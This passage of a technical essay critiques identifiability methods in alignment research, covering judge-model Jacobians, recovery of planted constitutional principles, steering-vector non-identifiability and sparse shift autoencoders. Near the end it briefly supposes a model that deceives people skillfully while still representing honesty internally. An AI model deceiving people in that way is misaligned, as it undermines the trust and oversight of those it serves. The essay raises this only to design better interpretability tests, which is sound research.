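For the judge, the only measured quantity is the chance of picking A, ημ + (1 − η)/2, so the Jacobian is

J = [μ − 1/2, η]

At η = 0.5 and μ = 0.7, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to η and μ form the row [0.2, 0.5]. A single row can't identify two parameters. If η rises by 0.05 and μ falls by 0.02, the prediction changes, to first order, by 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0. More labels of the same kind add identical rows, so they can't separate η from μ.

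A new kind of measurement adds a different row to the Jacobian. If the judge may abstain and does so exactly when not attending, the abstention rate is 1 − η, which adds the row [−1, 0]. Labels from attentive experts measure μ and add the row [0, 1]. Either row brings the rank to two, but the smallest singular value, which measures how strongly the measurements constrain the least certain combination of parameters, is 0.49 with abstentions and 0.18 with expert labels. If A were better on only 51% of pairs, these values would be 0.50 and 0.009, so expert labels would leave attention almost undetermined despite the full rank. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) describes the same pattern for mixed signals, where extra constraints shrink the null space and raise the smallest singular value.

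The test also works for the weights of written principles. If two principles imply the same choice in every comparison, their columns are identical and the table lacks full column rank. However, the test is local, so a factor model with two separate solutions could pass it at both. Profile likelihood is slower, but it covers a parameter's whole range, so it can reveal the other solution.

### Planting known principles

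Researchers can also plant principles in a dataset and see whether a method recovers them. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) took five principles from the original Constitutional AI paper and 150 pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They kept the rejected response in each pair, had GPT-4o rewrite it to follow one of the principles, and used the rewrite as the preferred response. They then extracted constitutions from 100 pairs and tested them on the other 50.

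They compared the original ICAI method with two revisions. One asks for more general principles and keeps the most central principle in each cluster. The other also groups similar pairs before asking for principles. A language model used each constitution to regenerate the preferences, and in a separate test a language model rated the constitution's similarity to the planted one:

| Constitution | Preferences regenerated | Similarity to planted principles (1 to 10) |
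|---|---|---|
| Original ICAI | 92% | 5.0 |
| More general principles | 94% | 5.0 |
| Similar pairs grouped first | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated principles | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| Planted principles | Not reported | 5.8 |

On a scale where the unrelated list's similarity score (2.2) is 0% and the planted list's (5.8) is 100%, the recovered lists score 78% to 89%. But the rater is a poor instrument, as Henneking and Beger recognize, because it gives the planted list only 5.8 out of 10 for similarity to itself. The differences in the regenerated preferences are also tiny, since each test pair counts for two percentage points.

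The high percentages don't show that the methods found the planted principles. Every preferred response was a GPT-4o rewrite and every rejected one was an original, so "prefer the more careful and polished response" might reproduce the preferences almost as well as the planted principles. Even when given unrelated principles, the language model chose the rewrite 62.5% of the time, which Henneking and Beger attribute to its tendency to avoid choosing harmful text. In a stricter test, GPT-4o would write both responses, one to follow a planted principle and the other to follow a plausible rival. Success with planted principles may also not carry over to human choices. On 500 unmodified test pairs from the same source, the model reproduced about 61% of preferences with the extracted constitutions, compared with 57% with the unrelated one.

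*Beyond Prediction* (2026), which tests whether language models can state a rule they have learned from examples, scores prediction and recovery separately. A recovered rule has to match the target rule across all possible inputs, which is stricter than predicting held-out cases. Suppose the target rule is to accept a response that meets at least two of three standards: honesty, harm avoidance and privacy. The rule "accept honest responses" gives the same result for six of the eight possible combinations. If the other two are rare in the test data, the wrong rule will predict almost perfectly.

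These experiments test whether a method can recover principles from a dataset. Testing whether it can recover them from a model would require training the model on a known constitution and giving the method only the model's choices. Henneking and Beger suggest part of this as future work, in which a model would label the pairs and ICAI would explain its labels. *ATLAS* (2026) starts from a small Gemma model trained on a constitution, but it tests whether the training leaves an internal structure that researchers can find again in another model and in recordings from mouse brains. It does not test whether an outsider could reconstruct the constitution.

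Such a test would need a check that the training worked. If training on "protect privacy" left the model's choices unchanged, a method that omitted privacy would be correct. Before counting an omission as an error, researchers would therefore have to compare the model with its earlier version on prompts where each principle applies.

### Steering vectors and what they leave open

Researchers can inspect a language model's internals, so they might hope to find its values there directly. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To make a steering vector v for politeness, researchers average the activations over polite prompts and subtract the average over rude ones. They then multiply v by a strength α and add the result to the activations for a new prompt. If the output becomes more polite, this might suggest that v is the model's own representation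 of politeness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the output doesn't single out v. For small changes, steering changes the model's scores for the next token by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian of those scores with respect to the activations. If v₀ is in the null space of J, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

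Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Suppose there are three activations and two output scores, and J has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, −1) both change the scores by (1, 0), because their difference, (1, 1, −1), has no effect.

The proof uses the same J for every prompt, but J changes with the prompt. If J has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for a second prompt, the same two vectors change the scores by (1, 0) and (2, 1). Every direction then affects the scores for at least one of the two prompts. v₀ is undetectable only if it lies in the null space of J for every prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not show that such a direction exists in a real model.

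Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate how much of the activation space is unused. Across 200 prompts, activations varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. However, 200 prompts with one activation vector each can't reveal variation in more than 199 dimensions. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could also still change the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rarely used directions are the same as those that don't affect the output.

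Venkatesh and Kurapath's main experiment used these two models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random vectors of length 1, at right angles to v, and had classifiers rate the outputs for 100 prompts. They compared steering with and without the random vector using Cohen's d, the difference in average ratings divided by their standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They treat values below 0.2 as equivalence.

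However, a random vector may leave politeness unchanged without being in the null space, because most directions have little to do with politeness. The vector may also be too short to matter. If v had a length of 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles would turn v by less than 6 degrees.

A second experiment, which used random vectors as long as v, measured the next-token scores directly. Adding the random vector moved Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as far as steering with v had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. Replacing v with a random vector moved the scores further still, a result Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize. This is expected if the two vectors' effects are unrelated, because replacing v removes one effect and adds the other, so the distance should be the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Llama, that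 is √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135.4, and the measured distance was 136.6. The added vectors therefore behaved like ordinary random directions, and the steered outputs were equivalent at most in the rated trait.

A small d also does not establish equivalence. With 100 independent ratings in each condition, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 on either side of d, so a value of 0.12 is compatible with both no difference and a difference of 0.4. An equivalence test requires the interval to lie within chosen limits. With limits of ±0.2, the test would need about 430 ratings per condition to have an 80% chance of passing, even if there were no true difference.

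Some of the reported differences also exceed the limit. With 50 random directions, the average d was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama. In a test of different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the prompts most like those used to make the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. But d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so noisier ratings should make d smaller for a given difference.

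Because d compares two steered outputs, interpreting it also requires an unsteered baseline. If steering hardly changes the truthfulness rating, any two vectors will seem equivalent. This matters most when Venkatesh and Kurapath compare v with a vector from another method, the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but d was only 0.19. Partly opposed vectors would normally push sentiment in opposite directions, so similar ratings might mean that neither had much effect. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and reversing it would change the cosine to +0.54.

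The experiments therefore don't establish that steering vectors are structurally non-identifiable, but the warning against naming a direction from its effects alone is sound. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. Its steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference, are nearly at right angles to one another (the largest cosine is 0.086), yet they change behavior along one shared axis of agency. Counting directions inside the model would therefore suggest five traits where its behavior would suggest one. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the difference in activations can't be used to determine whether steering will strengthen or weaken the intended concept, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same difference.

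### Assumptions that identify internal directions

Activations are additional data, and with suitable assumptions they can determine individual directions. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, study pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Their method explains each difference in activations with as few concept changes as possible. They prove that it recovers the direction of each concept up to order and scale under four assumptions:

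- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than activations.
- The changes are varied enough to span all of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Suppose half of the pairs differ only in honesty and the other half only in caution. Each pair then involves one change on the honesty and caution axes but two on axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the method rules out the rotated axes. If honesty and caution changed together in every pair, both sets of axes would need two changes per pair and the method could not distinguish them. The method resembles the search for simple structure in factor analysis, but here researchers can help meet the conditions by choosing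 the pairs.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B by correlating the recovered dimensions with known concepts, where 1 is perfect recovery. The method scored 0.89 to 0.91 on four simple datasets of word pairs. When the concepts were correlated with each other, it scored 0.90, while the best standard sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding concepts in activations, scored 0.58. The advantage was smaller on more realistic data, at 0.71 against 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal. A classifier trained on the labels reached 1.00 and 0.90 on these two datasets, so the method recovered only part of the relevant information in the activations.

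The theorem also assumes that researchers know how many concepts change, both in total and in an average pair. In practice they don't, and Joshi and colleagues used many more dimensions than there were concepts. They found that extra dimensions made recovery substantially worse but steering more accurate, so accurate steering is not good evidence that a method has found the right concepts.

A model that deceives people skillfully needs to represent whether a statement is honest, so even a correctly identified honesty direction would not show that the model values honesty. To connect the direction with a value, researchers could weaken it and see whether the model's choices change on the prompts where rival value sets predict different choices. If the model still chose the honest response as often as before, its choices would not seem to depend on that direction, however well the direction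 tracked honesty in text.
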